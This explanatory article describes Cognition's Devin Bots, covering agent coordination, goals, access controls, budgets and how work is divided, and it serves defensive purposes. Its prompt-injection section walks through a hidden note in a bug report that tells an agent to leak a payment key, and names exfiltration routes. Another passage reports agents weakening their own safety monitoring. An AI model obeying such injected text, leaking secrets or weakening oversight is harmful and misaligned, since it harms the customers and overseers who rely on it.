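# How Devin Bots coordinates teams of Devin agents on multi-week software projects

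## What Devin Bots is and what coordination work it takes over

Devin Bots is a software development product from Cognition, the American company that makes the AI coding agent Devin. Cognition launched it on 17 November 2026. A customer gives a Bot a goal, such as a new version of an existing app. The Bot breaks the goal into smaller jobs, assigns them to several Devin agents working at the same time, and keeps the project going for days or weeks. When it hits an obstacle or needs a decision, it messages someone. *Cognition launches Devin Bots, a persistent software development agent* (Shao, 2026), a *Fortune* report on the launch, described the Bot as a manager for teams of Devin agents.

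### From a request to a pull request

A coding agent is a language model connected to a computer. The model reads files, runs a command and uses the output to choose its next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or gives up. Each Devin agent has its own cloud computer with a command line, a code editor and a browser. *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024), Cognition's first announcement of Devin, lists the same tools. A session is one run of one agent on one task, and each session has its own conversation and machine.

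Suppose an engineer tells Devin that a shop's checkout page rejects valid postcodes. The agent starts from a copy of the repository, the shared store of the project's code and its change history. It finds and edits the code that checks postcodes, then runs the shop's website on its own machine and tries the checkout in the browser. If the page still rejects the postcode, the agent revises the code and tests it again. Once the fix works, it opens a pull request (PR), which shows the lines it proposes to remove and add but doesn't yet change the shared code.

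Opening the pull request starts continuous integration (CI), the automatic builds and tests that a team runs on each proposed change. Devin follows up on CI results by default, though administrators have been able to turn this off since 13 November 2026, according to Cognition's *Devin release notes for 2026* (2026). People comment on the change, and the agent revises it. Finally, someone merges the pull request, which makes it part of the code that everyone else builds on. Cognition advertises the end product as a pull request with passing CI and a screen recording of the fix. Real Python, a site for programmers, outlines much the same process in its reference entry *Devin*, with people following progress and stepping in at review points.

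According to WWT's *Devin's 2025 performance review*, a business partner's repost of Cognition's own assessment, Devin did best on tasks that had clear requirements and a checkable result and would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. Models have improved since, so the size of task that fits in one session has presumably grown. A project of several weeks is still far larger, so someone has to divide it into work packages, each small and clear enough to give to one agent.

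### Running several agents by hand

Say the same shop wants to let customers save their delivery addresses. That needs a new database table, server code to read and write it, and a screen in the app. An engineer could assign these parts to three agents, but first has to decide what format the server will use to send addresses to the app. Otherwise the server and app agents may choose different formats, and the feature won't work even though each part passes its own tests.

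Someone also has to write the agents' instructions. An agent starts with the repository and whatever background its users have supplied, and it has no access to what the team agreed in conversation. Cognition's *Devin Docs* compares writing down this background to onboarding a new employee. Some of it also goes out of date while the agents are working. If the database agent finds halfway through that addresses need a country code, the agents working on the server and the screen will carry on without one until somebody tells them.

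Stuck agents can be hard to spot. An agent that lacks a password may stop and ask for it, which is easy to deal with if the engineer sees the question. But until the engineer opens the session and reads it, an agent that keeps trying variations of a fix that can't work looks a lot like one that is making progress.

Merging can also cause problems. All three agents copied the repository at the start, so once the first pull request is merged, the other two are based on an outdated version of the code. If two agents edited the same lines, the version-control software reports a conflict and someone has to reconcile the edits. If they edited different lines that depend on each other, the shop may break without the software reporting a conflict. So the engineer merges in a sensible order (here the database, then the server, then the screen) and retests the remaining changes after each merge.

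A team of three agents has three pairs whose work might conflict, and a team of twenty has 190. Most of those pairs will never touch the same code, but somebody has to work out which ones will.

Cognition listed similar tasks when it first gave coordination work to an agent. In *Devin can now Manage Devins* (2026), a main session scopes the work, assigns the pieces, monitors progress, resolves conflicts and compiles the results.

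### The claim that coordination is the bottleneck

Cognition's case for Bots rests on the idea that the bottleneck for an engineering team is now directing agents, more than writing code. "Bottleneck" is shorthand for what the company's remarks imply, not a quotation. Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026), which announced a funding round in September, recalled the company's founding belief that "engineers should operate more like architects and delegate execution to swarms of agents". Wu argued to Shao that as models become more capable, engineers need more ways to direct them and to inspect the results. A week after the launch, Cognition held a conference in Tokyo, and the headline of DeveloperZine's *「チームの限界を決めるのは、技術ではなく目標の大きさ」Cognition社内とみずほ証券、DeNAら日本企業のDevin活用* (2026) translates roughly as "what sets a team's limit is the size of its goals, not technology".

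These are a vendor's arguments, not measurements, and they treat two kinds of work as one. Dispatching means dividing up the project, keeping the agents supplied and unblocked, and putting their changes in the right order. Judgment means deciding what the software should do and whether a finished change is good enough. A Bot could take over all the dispatching and still leave engineers busier than before, because more agents produce more pull requests to judge. Wu's remark about inspecting results is consistent with this.

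It's also unclear whether an agent would be good at dispatching work. The 2025 review that WWT reposted rated Devin as senior at understanding a codebase, junior at execution, and weak in soft skills. Managing a team relies heavily on soft skills, although managing Devin agents presumably takes less tact than managing people.

In one early customer's account, a Bot took over the dispatching and people kept the judgment. 芳賀 (2026), an engineer at the Japanese workflow-software company kickflow, describes in *Devin Bot に毎朝のパフォーマンス改善を任せてみた* giving a Bot the standing job of finding and fixing slow code. Ten days after the launch, 芳賀 listed the work left for people as answering the Bot's questions and reviewing the pull requests that arrived. But fixes for slow code are mostly independent of one another, so there was much less to coordinate than in the saved-addresses example, where the server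 code needs the table and the screen needs the server.

### From Devin to Devin Bots

Cognition announced Devin on 12 March 2024 and called it the first AI software engineer. For its first two years, engineers usually assigned one agent to each task and could start as many sessions as they could keep track of.

On 19 March 2026, Cognition let Devin manage other Devins. A main session could now split a large task, start child sessions, instruct them, and stop them if needed. Each child was a full Devin with its own virtual machine and could test its changes before reporting back. The engineer could still open any child session and write to it directly.

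By April 2026 Devin could also schedule recurring sessions for itself. Cognition later made scheduling part of a broader feature, Automations, which starts a session without a new request at a set time of day or when an event occurs in a connected service, such as a Slack message. By October the company's documentation also described a memory that carried preferences and lessons from one session to the next, and a persistent Devin that monitored a Slack channel and sorted incoming bug reports.

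In July 2026 Cognition bought the Interaction Company, the startup behind the AI personal assistant Poke. Cognition's welcome note is dated 23 July. Shao reported that Bots incorporate the startup's technology and that colleagues can share a Bot over iMessage.

The last addition before the launch, on 11 November, was a small one that let Devin set itself reminders, so that a session could wake up later and carry on. Six days later, Cognition launched Bots, which its *release notes* define as "always-on Devins with their own identity, memory and permissions". A Bot takes a goal, runs sessions in parallel, and keeps each one going until its pull request is ready to merge.

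Much of that description already applied to ordinary Devin before Cognition's additions in November. In October, Cognition's *Meet Devin, your team's autonomous software engineer* advertised an agent that splits a big task across parallel cloud agents, manages them, and keeps working until the pull request is ready.

### How a Bot differs from a session with child sessions

芳賀 compared a Bot with an ordinary session that does its own work. A Bot is more like a session that starts child sessions, which Devin has been able to do since March. The table combines 芳賀's observations with Cognition's account of managed Devins.

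| | Session that starts child sessions | Bot |
|---|---|---|
| What a person hands over | A large task | A role or an outcome |
| When it ends | On finishing the task | When someone archives or deletes the Bot |
| Where results arrive | In the main session | In the Bot's chat, along with its questions |
| Memory | The individual user's | The Bot's own, common to everyone who uses it |

A Bot lasts longer than an ordinary Devin session, though the difference is a little blurry because sessions can now set reminders too. A session is a single conversation, and if someone tags Devin in a Slack thread whose session is too old to resume, Devin starts a new one. A Bot exists apart from any conversation. At kickflow, 芳賀 found that closing the chat window didn't affect the next morning's run, and that several chats all led to the same Bot with the same memory.

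Ownership changes more clearly. A session acts for the person who started it, while a Bot joins the team's Slack as its own member, and administrators decide which repositories and tools it can reach. When the kickflow Bot set up its daily run, it registered the automation under its own name, and 芳賀 was at first puzzled not to find it in the personal list. For a project of several weeks, this probably matters more than the parallel agents, because if the engineer who set the goal goes on holiday or changes teams, a colleague can continue working with a coordinator that still has the project's history.

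A Bot also seems not to write code itself. 芳賀 reported that the kickflow Bot wrote no code and only managed child sessions. This is one customer's observation of one Bot, but it is consistent with Cognition's description of a Bot as something that runs Devin sessions.

### Dots and Duet

OpenAI and Anthropic both supply models to Cognition and compete with it, and both have released their own always-on agents. According to Shao, OpenAI's Dots works with Codex, the company's coding product, to run teams of agents on development tasks, and Anthropic's Duet is a similar product that can connect to Claude Code. Shao says Dots and Duet are general-purpose agents that can also handle coding, whereas Cognition built Bots for software development. Early use of Dots fits this distinction. DeveloperZine's *メールも請求書も「頼むだけ」* (2026) is an interview with a user who has it answer email, draft invoices, enter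 appointments and operate a 3D printer at home. The distinction isn't strict, since Cognition also offers a Bot template called DevinDash that orders food through DoorDash. Wu argues that Cognition has an advantage over both rivals because it can use several labs' models as well as its own, so a Bot can plan with one model and write routine code with a faster, cheaper one.

### Availability and price

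Dozens of customers, including Decagon, Fireworks AI and Reducto, had early access to Bots before the launch. Customers create Bots from the "Bots" entry in the sidebar of Devin's web app, starting from a template or a description of the outcome they want. They can reach a Bot in the web app, on Slack, by text message or by phone. Cognition presented the product in Japan on 24 November, as reported in DeveloperZine's *Cognition、目標を受けて複数のDevinを指揮する「Devin Bots」を国内発表* (2026).

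Cognition's release notes announced Bots without giving a price or listing the plans that include them. Cognition bills for Devin in general in two ways. Individuals and smaller teams choose a Free, Pro, Max or Teams plan, and their usage draws on an included quota, then on-demand credits. Pro started at $20 a month in June 2026. Enterprise customers pay by the Agent Compute Unit (ACU), Cognition's measure of how much work Devin has done, at the rate in their order form.

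Bots also appear to be billed by usage. Cognition has added a Bots tab to the page where members check their usage, and customers can give each Bot its own budget. If so, a Bot's cost would depend on how many sessions it starts and how long they run, and the monthly subscription price would be a poor guide to it. Wu told Shao that developers will "especially want to optimize cost" with products that do so much more work than before.

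## Setting up a Bot: its goal, access and budget

### The goal

Cognition's templates for Bots include a QA engineer, a code reviewer and an on-call engineer, which responds when live software breaks. A template sets the Bot's role, but someone still has to specify the result it should produce.

In December, Cognition (2026) gave three examples of what Bots were already doing: holding P99 latency below 150 milliseconds, shipping a fix for every bug report, and keeping Android apps at parity with their iPhone versions. P99 latency is the response time that 99% of requests stay within. The latency goal is the easiest of the three to set, because monitoring software measures P99 latency and anyone can check whether it is below the limit. Parity has to be defined first, because an Android app shouldn't copy every iPhone gesture. The bug-report goal needs limits, because some reports are duplicates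 and others describe features that work as intended.

Suppose the shop from the previous section has a slow checkout. A weak goal would be:

> Make the checkout faster.

The Bot can't tell from this when it has succeeded. It could also reach the goal by skipping the stock check, which would speed up the checkout and sell goods the shop doesn't have. A stronger version would be:

> Keep P99 latency for checkout requests under 150 milliseconds, measured on the live site over each full day. Don't change prices, stock checks or anything the customer sees. Start with the slowest requests, and if two fixes would both reach the target, choose the simpler one. Take tasks only from the "Checkout speed" column of the project board, and move each one to "In review" when its pull request is open. Post a summary in the team's Slack channel every Friday. Message the on-call engineer at once if latency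 passes 300 milliseconds.

Much of this matches the instructions that Wu described to Shao, which cover what to optimize, how to use the project board and when to send updates. An engineer could also request a video of the Bot's tests. The strong goal adds limits, which are probably the most important part, because an agent working towards one number may sacrifice anything that the number leaves out. Without the instructions about the board, a Bot and an engineer can pick up the same task at the same time.

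Facts about the codebase, such as where the tests are and which libraries the team avoids, can go in AGENTS.md, a file of instructions in the repository, instead of in the goal. Devin automatically loads up to 16 KiB of this file, or roughly 16,000 characters of English. For single sessions, Cognition's *Billing* documentation recommends short prompts and clearly scoped tasks with a well-defined end, both to save money and to get better work. A Bot's goal has to be broader, but vague wording will presumably do more harm there, because the Bot passes its interpretation of the goal to every agent it starts.

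### Machines, repositories and tools

An agent will usually follow the limits written in a goal, but it can misread or forget them. Access settings enforce limits, because an agent can't change a repository it can't reach.

According to Wu, running Bots on separate cloud machines keeps them away from the passwords and keys on engineers' laptops. Local Hands is an exception, because it lets a cloud session request permission to run commands and edit files on someone's own computer. Cognition's command-line guide says the person approves each action, but the release notes also mention Smart and Bypass modes for Local Hands. In Devin's command-line tool, Smart uses a fast model to decide which actions are safe to run without approval, and Bypass approves everything. If these modes work the same way in Local Hands, someone who connects a laptop in Bypass mode gives up most of the protection of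 a separate machine.

Companies can also run sessions on their own machines through the Outposts feature, for instance to reach internal services. The model's planning stays in Cognition's cloud, but the commands and file edits happen on the company's machines, which the company must isolate and monitor itself. Cognition recommends letting Devin install system software without a password only on machines dedicated to Devin and recycled after each session.

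Administrators also have to decide how much of the company's code each Bot needs. The checkout Bot needs the shop's website and server code but not the payroll system, even if the engineer who created it can open both. After the launch, Cognition began rolling out stricter sharing rules, which are off by default. Under these rules, a shared Bot can use only what someone has explicitly given it. Its list of repositories can't grow automatically to match access on GitHub, as a person's can.

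Many of the tools connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI agents to other software. Customers can set each MCP tool to Allow, Needs approval or Block. The shop might let the checkout Bot read the latency dashboard, require approval before it changes an alert, and block it from deleting anything. Customers can also widen access by accident. When someone signs in to a tool that the whole organization uses, everyone who can use the tool shares that sign-in. Devin shows a warning and suggests a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. Choosing "Always allow" on an approval request can also apply to everyone in the organization.

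Agents also need passwords and keys. Cognition tells customers to put these in Devin's Secrets store, where a secret can belong to the organization, a person, a repository or a single session. For cloud services such as Amazon's and Google's, Devin can use short-lived credentials instead of a stored key. These suit a project of several weeks because a stolen credential soon stops working, even if nobody notices the theft.

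A security profile is a reusable set of restrictions on a session's network connections, MCP tools and use of git. It can include a list of allowed web domains, and a session that needs another domain can ask a person to approve it. Cognition's documentation index describes attaching profiles to organizations, automations and sessions but doesn't list Bots separately, so an administrator should check that the sessions a Bot starts have the intended profile.

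### Who can give a Bot instructions

A Bot can have its own Slack app and handle, separate from @Devin, so people can message the Bot responsible for a particular job. Cognition's Slack guide lists admin approval as part of the setup. That is a good time to check the Bot's access, because once the app is in Slack, other people can use whatever access the Bot has.

The "Who can message" setting controls who can use a Bot. One option is "Anyone in your Slack workspace", which at a large company could include thousands of people with no connection to the project. Someone in marketing might ask the checkout Bot for a promotional banner, and the Bot might accept the request. Since everyone who uses a Bot shares its memory, a mistaken correction from one person could affect the work it does for others. A narrower setting seems better for any Bot that can change important code.

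Cognition's new sharing rules also cover individual Slack sessions, which only people with access can instruct. If someone else replies in the thread, Devin offers a one-click way to share the session with them. Under a change made before the launch, replies from people without access appear in the session's transcript but are not passed to the agent. Sharing with a group can also let the Bots in that group message one another. This is useful when one Bot's work depends on another's, but anyone who misleads one Bot may then be able to influence the other.

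Outsiders are a bigger risk, because the company can't discipline them and may not know who they are. Cognition now blocks the Smart and Bypass modes of Local Hands when outsiders can reach the Bot, or can reach another Bot that holds it. This prevents a stranger's message from leading to unapproved commands on an employee's laptop. It doesn't reduce the Bot's access to repositories or tools, so an administrator has to do that separately. Anthropic restricts Claude in Slack more broadly. According to its *For Slack admins*, Claude answers in channels shared with another company only where an administrator has turned it on, and then with limited access.

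### Prompt injection

An attacker can influence a Bot without messaging it. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, hoping the agent will follow them.

Suppose customers can report faults through a form on the shop's website, and the Bot assigns each report to an agent. One report describes a real problem with the postcode field. It also contains a note, in white text on a white background, telling any AI agent to copy the key for the payment service and upload it to a web address "for diagnostics". An employee sees only blank space below the description, but the agent receives the note as ordinary text, along with its instructions, and may take it for part of the job. AI companies train their models to ignore such notes, but the training doesn't always work.

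Some controls make it less likely that an agent will read or follow the note. Others limit what happens if it does.

| Control | Effect in this example | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting who can message the Bot | None, because the note came through the form. It would stop an attacker who wrote to the Bot directly | Chance |
| Having an employee rewrite customer reports before the Bot sees them | The hidden note never reaches the agent | Chance |
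| Separate cloud machine | The agent finds none of the keys on employees' laptops | Damage |
| Withholding the payment key | The agent has no payment key to copy | Damage |
| List of allowed domains | The upload to the attacker's address fails | Damage |
| Approval before a tool runs | A person can refuse a strange request | Damage |

Shao reported that Cognition's network controls are meant to prevent unauthorized data transfers even when a model follows malicious instructions. They can't block every way out. An agent that can write to GitHub could put the key in a pull request description, where the attacker can read it if the repository is public. Data can also leave through an employee's browser. An agent might add to its report an image whose web address contains the key, and the attacker's server receives the key as soon as the browser loads the image. Cognition has an optional setting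 that blocks images from other sites until someone clicks them.

Withholding the key is the most dependable control in the table, because an agent can't leak a key it doesn't have. The other controls are still worth using, since most agents need at least one secret. Cognition's descriptions of these controls don't include figures for how often attacks get past them.

### Changes that should need approval

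Most of a Bot's work doesn't need approval in advance, because an agent can edit code on its own machine and open a pull request without changing the shared code. If the Bot had to ask about every step, work would stop every night, and people would soon approve requests without reading them.

It makes sense to require approval for changes that are hard to undo. Changes to production data, the live records of real customers, are the clearest case. The team can reverse a bad code change, but if a script overwrites 40,000 delivery addresses, the shop has to restore them from a backup and may lose every address customers entered after it was made. The team may also be unable to recover a deleted database, though it can often recover a deleted branch of code.

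Releases need approval because they reach people outside the team. An engineer can withdraw a faulty app from the store but can't remove it from the phones of customers who have already installed it. A person should also approve any request for a new secret, and any change to an existing one, because nobody can undo a leak. The team has to replace the leaked secret in every system that uses it, often without knowing who has copied it.

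The list should also include the Bot's own permissions, schedules and monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. A Bot told to "clear anything that's slowing the checkout down" could make the same mistake if a security log is part of the slowdown.

Cognition provides some of these approvals. Each Bot has a switch that controls whether it can save automations without asking, and enterprise administrators can require a person's approval for every Bot. The "Needs approval" setting can cover any MCP tool that changes live data. Enterprise administrators can also stop Devin from using its GitHub permission for deployments, which put new versions of software into service.

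For everything else, the shop has to put the approval in the system that carries out the change. An instruction in the goal to ask before a release works only if the Bot recognizes that it is about to make one. If the release system requires an engineer's sign-off, a misunderstanding by the Bot only delays the release. The same applies to merging. Cognition recommends branch protection, a repository setting that blocks a merge until the required checks have passed, because Devin can introduce bugs or suggest insecure code.

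### What a Bot's work costs

The number of ACUs an agent uses depends mainly on the number and complexity of its actions, such as planning, reading code and using the browser. Machine time is usually a small part of the total. While an agent waits for a reply or for tests to finish, it uses only the little needed to keep the machine on, and by default it goes to sleep after five idle minutes. A Bot should therefore cost very little during a three-day wait for someone's decision, but may cost a lot if five agents spend an afternoon on a fix that can't work.

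Devin measures work in the same way on the smaller plans, but what happens when credits run out is different. On the Teams plan, automations use credits that the whole team shares, and they stop when the credits are gone. A Bot that relies on an automation for its daily run, as kickflow's does, could therefore stop running because colleagues used up the credits. Automatic top-ups prevent that, but then the credit balance no longer limits spending. Administrators can also set a default spending limit for each session.

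A Bot can also save money by using cheaper models for routine code. In Devin generally, a router called Adaptive picks a model for each task, and a mode called Fusion pairs a leading model with a cheaper "sidekick".

The cheaper models now score fairly close to the expensive ones. On FrontierCode 1.1, a coding benchmark, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 58.1% at its low-effort setting for $0.21 per task, according to Cognition. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 58.4% at about an eighth of the cost of the older Sonnet 5, and Sonnet 5.5 scored 64.4%. This six-point gap matters little when the task is renaming a field and the tests will catch a mistake. It matters more when the Bot is deciding how the server should send addresses to the app, because a bad decision can spoil the work of every agent that relies on it. The cost per task also excludes the time an engineer spends reviewing a failed attempt.

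Cognition's savings figures are harder to use because they are best cases for Devin in general. The company advertises frontier performance for up to 60% less by mixing models, and it announced in December that all Devin sessions had become up to 40% more cost-efficient. A customer would learn more by running a Bot on a small part of the project for a week and checking the bill.

Customers can measure a Bot's own budget against the results it delivers, according to Shao. They have to choose those results carefully, because counting merged pull requests would reward a Bot for splitting its work into tiny changes. For the checkout Bot, the cost of each millisecond saved would be a better measure until latency reaches the target. After that, the Bot's job is to keep latency there, so a month with nothing to fix would be a good result.

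### When a parent budget runs out

Enterprise customers can also limit spending across departments with a Cognition feature called Budgets, which in late November 2026 was still in beta and available only on request. Budgets form a tree of up to three levels, with the whole account at the top. Each budget sets a monthly limit for one or more organizations, Devin's term for the separate workspaces inside a company's account. Usage in a budget also counts towards every budget above it, and when a budget runs out, work stops in all the budgets below it.

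Suppose the shop's parent company has a budget for Engineering, with smaller ones for Storefront, where the checkout Bot works, and Data. The billing month runs from 15 November to 14 December. On 3 December the figures are:

| Budget | Monthly limit (ACUs) | Used so far (ACUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole account | 100,000 | 41,000 |
| Engineering | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Storefront, under Engineering | 6,000 | 4,500 |
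| Data, under Engineering | 6,000 | 5,500 |

Cognition allows the two smaller limits to add up to more than Engineering's 10,000. Storefront has 1,500 ACUs left and the account has 59,000, but Engineering has none, so the checkout project stops. The Bot can't start new sessions, and its running agents go to sleep. Devin Review, Cognition's code review tool, also stops accepting new reviews, so pull requests already open may have to wait too.

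Engineering's budget ran out, and only someone who manages the account budget can raise its limit. Engineering's budget manager can raise Storefront's limit, but that won't help because Storefront still has 1,500 ACUs left. If an account budget manager sets a temporary limit of 12,000 for Engineering, Storefront can use those 1,500 ACUs and Data can use its remaining 500. The temporary limit ends with the billing month, and Engineering starts again with 10,000 on 15 December.

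If nobody acts, the project is idle for 12 days. Other people will keep changing the shop's code in the meantime, so the agents will return to outdated copies. An agent that stops halfway through a change to a shared test database could leave it unusable for everyone. Before a Bot starts work that can't safely be interrupted, someone should check how much is left in every budget above it, including those that other teams can use up.

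Cognition hasn't documented whether a Bot's own budget is part of this tree. Its Budgets guide covers organizations and individual users but doesn't mention Bots. It's also unclear whether a Bot that uses up its own budget puts its agents to sleep or lets them finish.

An enterprise customer can get a documented limit by giving the project its own organization and budget. Cognition's guide gives the example of a software migration limited to 5,000 ACUs a month. The limit should also apply to a Bot's project if all the Bot's sessions run in that organization. It wouldn't protect the project if the department's budget ran out first.

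## How a Bot divides a project among Devin agents

According to Cognition's launch notes for Bots, a Bot breaks the work down and runs Devin sessions in parallel, each on its own cloud machine. The notes cover this step in one sentence, but Cognition's guide to "managed Devins", its name for child sessions, has much more detail about how any Devin session can coordinate others. A Bot probably works in much the same way, and in the guide Cognition recommends using a Bot to anyone who wants a persistent coordinator.

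### From a request to child sessions

One of the guide's examples is a migration of 50 files from REST to GraphQL, two ways for an app to request data from a server. REST usually gives each kind of data its own web address, while GraphQL has the app send a query listing the fields it needs, usually to a single address. Switching means rewriting every piece of code that requests data.

The coordinator starts by analyzing the codebase and grouping the files into independent work packages. Suppose ten files belong to an online shop's product pages and share a function that fetches prices. They should probably go in one package, because otherwise two agents might rewrite the function in different ways.

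The coordinator then starts one child session per package, all at the same time, and writes the instructions for each. It can also attach a skill (a saved procedure for a recurring job) and set a limit in ACUs. For this migration, the skill could include a file someone has already converted, so every agent follows the same pattern.

The coordinator can sleep while the agents work, and it wakes automatically when a child session finishes or needs input. This means it doesn't have to keep checking ten sessions, and an agent's question no longer has to wait for the next check. The feature seems to be recent, because Cognition's October version of the guide listed the other controls but not this one.

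An agent may keep retrying a bad fix without finishing or asking for help, so the coordinator can also set itself reminders to check on long sessions. It can track how many ACUs each agent has used. If nine agents have used about 5 ACUs each and the tenth has used 20, something may be wrong. The coordinator can then read the full record of that agent's work, a feature Cognition announced in March. It might find that the agent is requesting a field that the server doesn't offer. It could send a correction, put the session to sleep until another agent has added the field, or end the session and start a new one with better instructions. Once the agents have finished, the coordinator resolves any conflicts and compiles the results.

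By default, Devin starts child sessions without asking. Someone who wants to see each batch first can turn off "Auto-approve child sessions" in their preferences. They can then catch a bad division before the agents have done any work. For example, an engineer might notice that two packages both change the login code. But approving every batch for several weeks would bring back some of the work that a Bot is meant to take over, so checking the first few may be enough.

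### Which features Cognition describes for Bots

Most of this detail comes from documentation about Devin sessions in general. The table shows where Cognition describes each feature.

| Feature | Where the description comes from |
|---|---|
| Dividing a goal, running parallel sessions on separate machines, and keeping each going until its pull request is ready | Launch notes for Bots |
| Choosing different models for planning, design and other parts of a project | Wu's interview with Shao about Bots |
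| Messages between Bots | Release notes for Bots |
| Instructions and ACU limits for child sessions, messages to them, and putting them to sleep or ending them | Guide for any Devin session |
| Reading a child session's full record | March announcement about ordinary sessions |
| Approval before child sessions start | Guide for any Devin session |
| Running the agents from a script | Guide for any Devin session |

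Cognition calls Bots "always-on Devins", so they presumably have all of these features. Approval is the least certain, because it depends on a personal preference and a Bot has its own identity. A team that wants to approve each batch should check whether the setting works for sessions its Bot starts.

### Running the agents from a script

A coordinator normally decides what to do next as results come in. Cognition's *Dynamic Workflows* documentation describes a more rigid alternative. Devin writes a Python script that sets which agents run, in what order and with what instructions. A person approves the script before it runs, unless they have turned on automatic approval. The feature is off for enterprise customers until an administrator enables it.

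Suppose the shop wants to make 30 screens easier to use for people with poor eyesight. For each screen, the script could start one agent to list the problems, a second to fix them, and a third to check the fixes. Each agent returns its results in a fixed format, so the script can insert them into the next agent's instructions. By default, the agents are on separate machines and can't see one another's files, so they pass code along as git branches, which are separate lines of changes in the repository.

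The script records each agent's result, so if the run stops after 20 screens, Devin can resume it without repeating the finished work. If someone edits one agent's instructions, only that agent and the later ones that depend on it run again. For this to work, the script has to make the same calls every time, so its logic can't depend on today's date or a random number.

Cognition recommends workflows for about five or more independent tasks whose results need combining, or for work that goes through stages. It advises against them for tightly connected work and for mechanical edits that an ordinary program could make faster and more reliably. It also suggests trying a workflow on one directory before the whole repository, because every agent is a full Devin session and the cost adds up.

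A run can last at most seven days, so a workflow could handle one phase of a longer project. Something else has to decide what the next phase should be, and a Bot seems well suited to that job.

### Specialized Bots and Bots that hold other Bots

A team can also divide the work among several Bots with different jobs. Suppose the shop has a QA Bot, which tests the live site, and a Developer Bot, which fixes code. The QA Bot finds that the checkout loses the customer's address when they press the back button. It sends the Developer Bot a message with a recording and the steps to reproduce the bug. The Developer Bot starts a Devin agent to fix it, and the QA Bot repeats the steps on the new version.

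Cognition's QA template and group messaging should make it possible to use several Bots on a project instead of one. The advantage is that each Bot can have only the access its job requires. The QA Bot, for example, needs a browser and a test account but doesn't need to change code.

Each Bot has its own memory. If an engineer tells the Developer Bot that the back button is supposed to clear the address, the QA Bot may still report this as a bug again the next week. The two Bots could also waste money if one keeps changing the behavior and the other keeps reporting the change. A shared document of decisions would help, as would a rule that a person settles any bug that comes back twice.

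Bots can apparently also be inside other Bots, though the evidence is slight. Cognition's release notes mention "any Bot holding this Bot" in an entry about access to people's computers, but don't explain the term. It probably means that one Bot can direct another. A lead Bot for the shop's new app might hold one Bot for the server and one for the screens, and each would start its own agents. The lead Bot would then not have to follow dozens of sessions, but its decisions would pass through two Bots before reaching the agent writing the code, and could be distorted each time.

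### How large a package should be

Cognition's rule of thumb is that Devin can most likely do a task that a person can do in three hours. The figure in the 2025 review that WWT reposted is four to eight hours of a junior engineer's time. The two figures may describe tasks of similar size, since an experienced engineer works faster.

Larger packages are riskier, partly because they add more to an agent's context, which is everything it has to take into account: its instructions, the code it has read, and the output of each command. As Cognition argued in March, an agent that does too much in one session accumulates context, loses focus, and does each part less well. A new agent starts with a clean context and one narrow job.

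Very small packages add overhead because every agent has to read enough of the code to get started and every pull request needs a review. They also create more pairs of packages that might conflict. Twelve packages form 66 pairs, and splitting each package into three makes 36 packages and 630 pairs.

The best way to divide a project is often into tasks whose results the agents can check themselves. Cognition advises customers to give explicit completion criteria and make tasks easy to verify. An agent can check "Fix the postcode field" by entering a postcode and seeing what happens, but it can't check "Build the server half of saved addresses" until somebody has decided what the app will send.

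### How much time parallel work can save

Suppose a Bot divides a project into twelve packages of three hours each. Four of them must be done in order: the database table for saved addresses, the server code that uses the table, the app screen that calls the server, and a test of the whole feature. The other eight can be done at any time. One agent working alone would need 36 hours. The four sequential packages take 12 hours, so the project takes at least 12 hours however many agents the Bot adds.

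| Agents | Shortest possible time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36 hours |
| 2 | 18 hours |
| 3 | 12 hours |
| 12 | 12 hours |

Three agents are enough, and a fourth would save no time. One works through the chain while the other two do four independent packages each.

To finish sooner, the Bot has to shorten the chain. It could spend an hour deciding exactly how the database, server and app will represent an address. Three agents could then build the table, the server code and the screen at the same time, testing with made-up addresses, before one of them tests the whole feature. The chain would then take seven hours: one to decide, three to build and three to test. With six agents, the other eight packages would fit into the same seven hours. But if the decision turns out to be wrong, for example because nobody thought of the country code, three agents have to redo their work instead of one.

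These times don't include waiting for people to review and merge the work. If each package in the original chain had to wait until the next morning for that, the chain would take four days. Cognition's documentation describes a partial solution, stacked pull requests, in which Devin splits a large change into an ordered series. Each pull request builds on the one before it, so work on the next can begin before anyone has merged the previous one.

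### Fixing interfaces and assigning files

The address format is an interface, an agreement about what two parts of a program will exchange. A Bot should settle any interface that several agents depend on before starting those agents. Cognition's security product follows a similar order. When a customer asks for a scan split across repositories, Devin first builds a threat model, a description of what an attacker might try, and then starts one scan for each repository.

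The Bot also has to decide which agent may edit which files. Cognition insists on this when agents in a workflow share one machine, because they would otherwise overwrite each other's edits. When agents work on separate machines, the conflicts appear when the team merges the changes.

Files that every feature touches are hard to divide among agents. If eight agents each add a screen to an app that lists all its screens in a single file, their pull requests may all conflict, even though the screens are unrelated. To avoid this, the Bot could use one short session to add all eight entries before the agents start, or have a single agent edit the file at the end.

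If two packages keep needing the same design decisions, they are probably one package. Giving both to one agent takes longer but avoids having to keep two agents in agreement.

### Cognition's 2025 case against multiple agents

Cognition used to argue against dividing coding work among agents. In June 2025 Walden Yan, its cofounder and chief product officer, published the post "Don't Build Multi-Agents". According to the reference page *Cognition / Devin*, Yan's first principle was that agents should share the full record of their work, because an agent that receives only a message about its subtask doesn't know what the other agents have already decided.

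The other principle was that every action involves decisions that nobody wrote down. One agent may store postcodes without spaces while another searches for them with spaces. Both choices are reasonable and both agents' tests pass, but the shop's address search fails. A single agent would be more likely to stay consistent, because its earlier choice would still be in its context.

Yan made the same case in a talk that September. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) compares dividing a task among agents to a game of telephone, and uses a clone of the mobile game Flappy Bird as an example. If one agent builds the scenery and another builds the bird, each part might work on its own but belong in a different game.

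Yan thought that letting the agents talk to each other wasn't enough. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system*, a discussion of the post, quotes Yan as saying that people are good at telling one another what matters but that "this efficiency takes nontrivial intelligence". Yan also described older coding tools in which a large model explained an edit and a small model made it. The small model often got the edit wrong because the explanation was slightly ambiguous. The advice for 2025 was to use one agent and manage its context carefully.

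### How Cognition's position has changed

By April 2026, Cognition had built some multi-agent features into Devin and said that conditions had changed. Yan, still cautious, wrote on Cognition's blog that a narrower class of systems now works, in which "agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded", meaning that one agent changes the code while others advise it or review its work.

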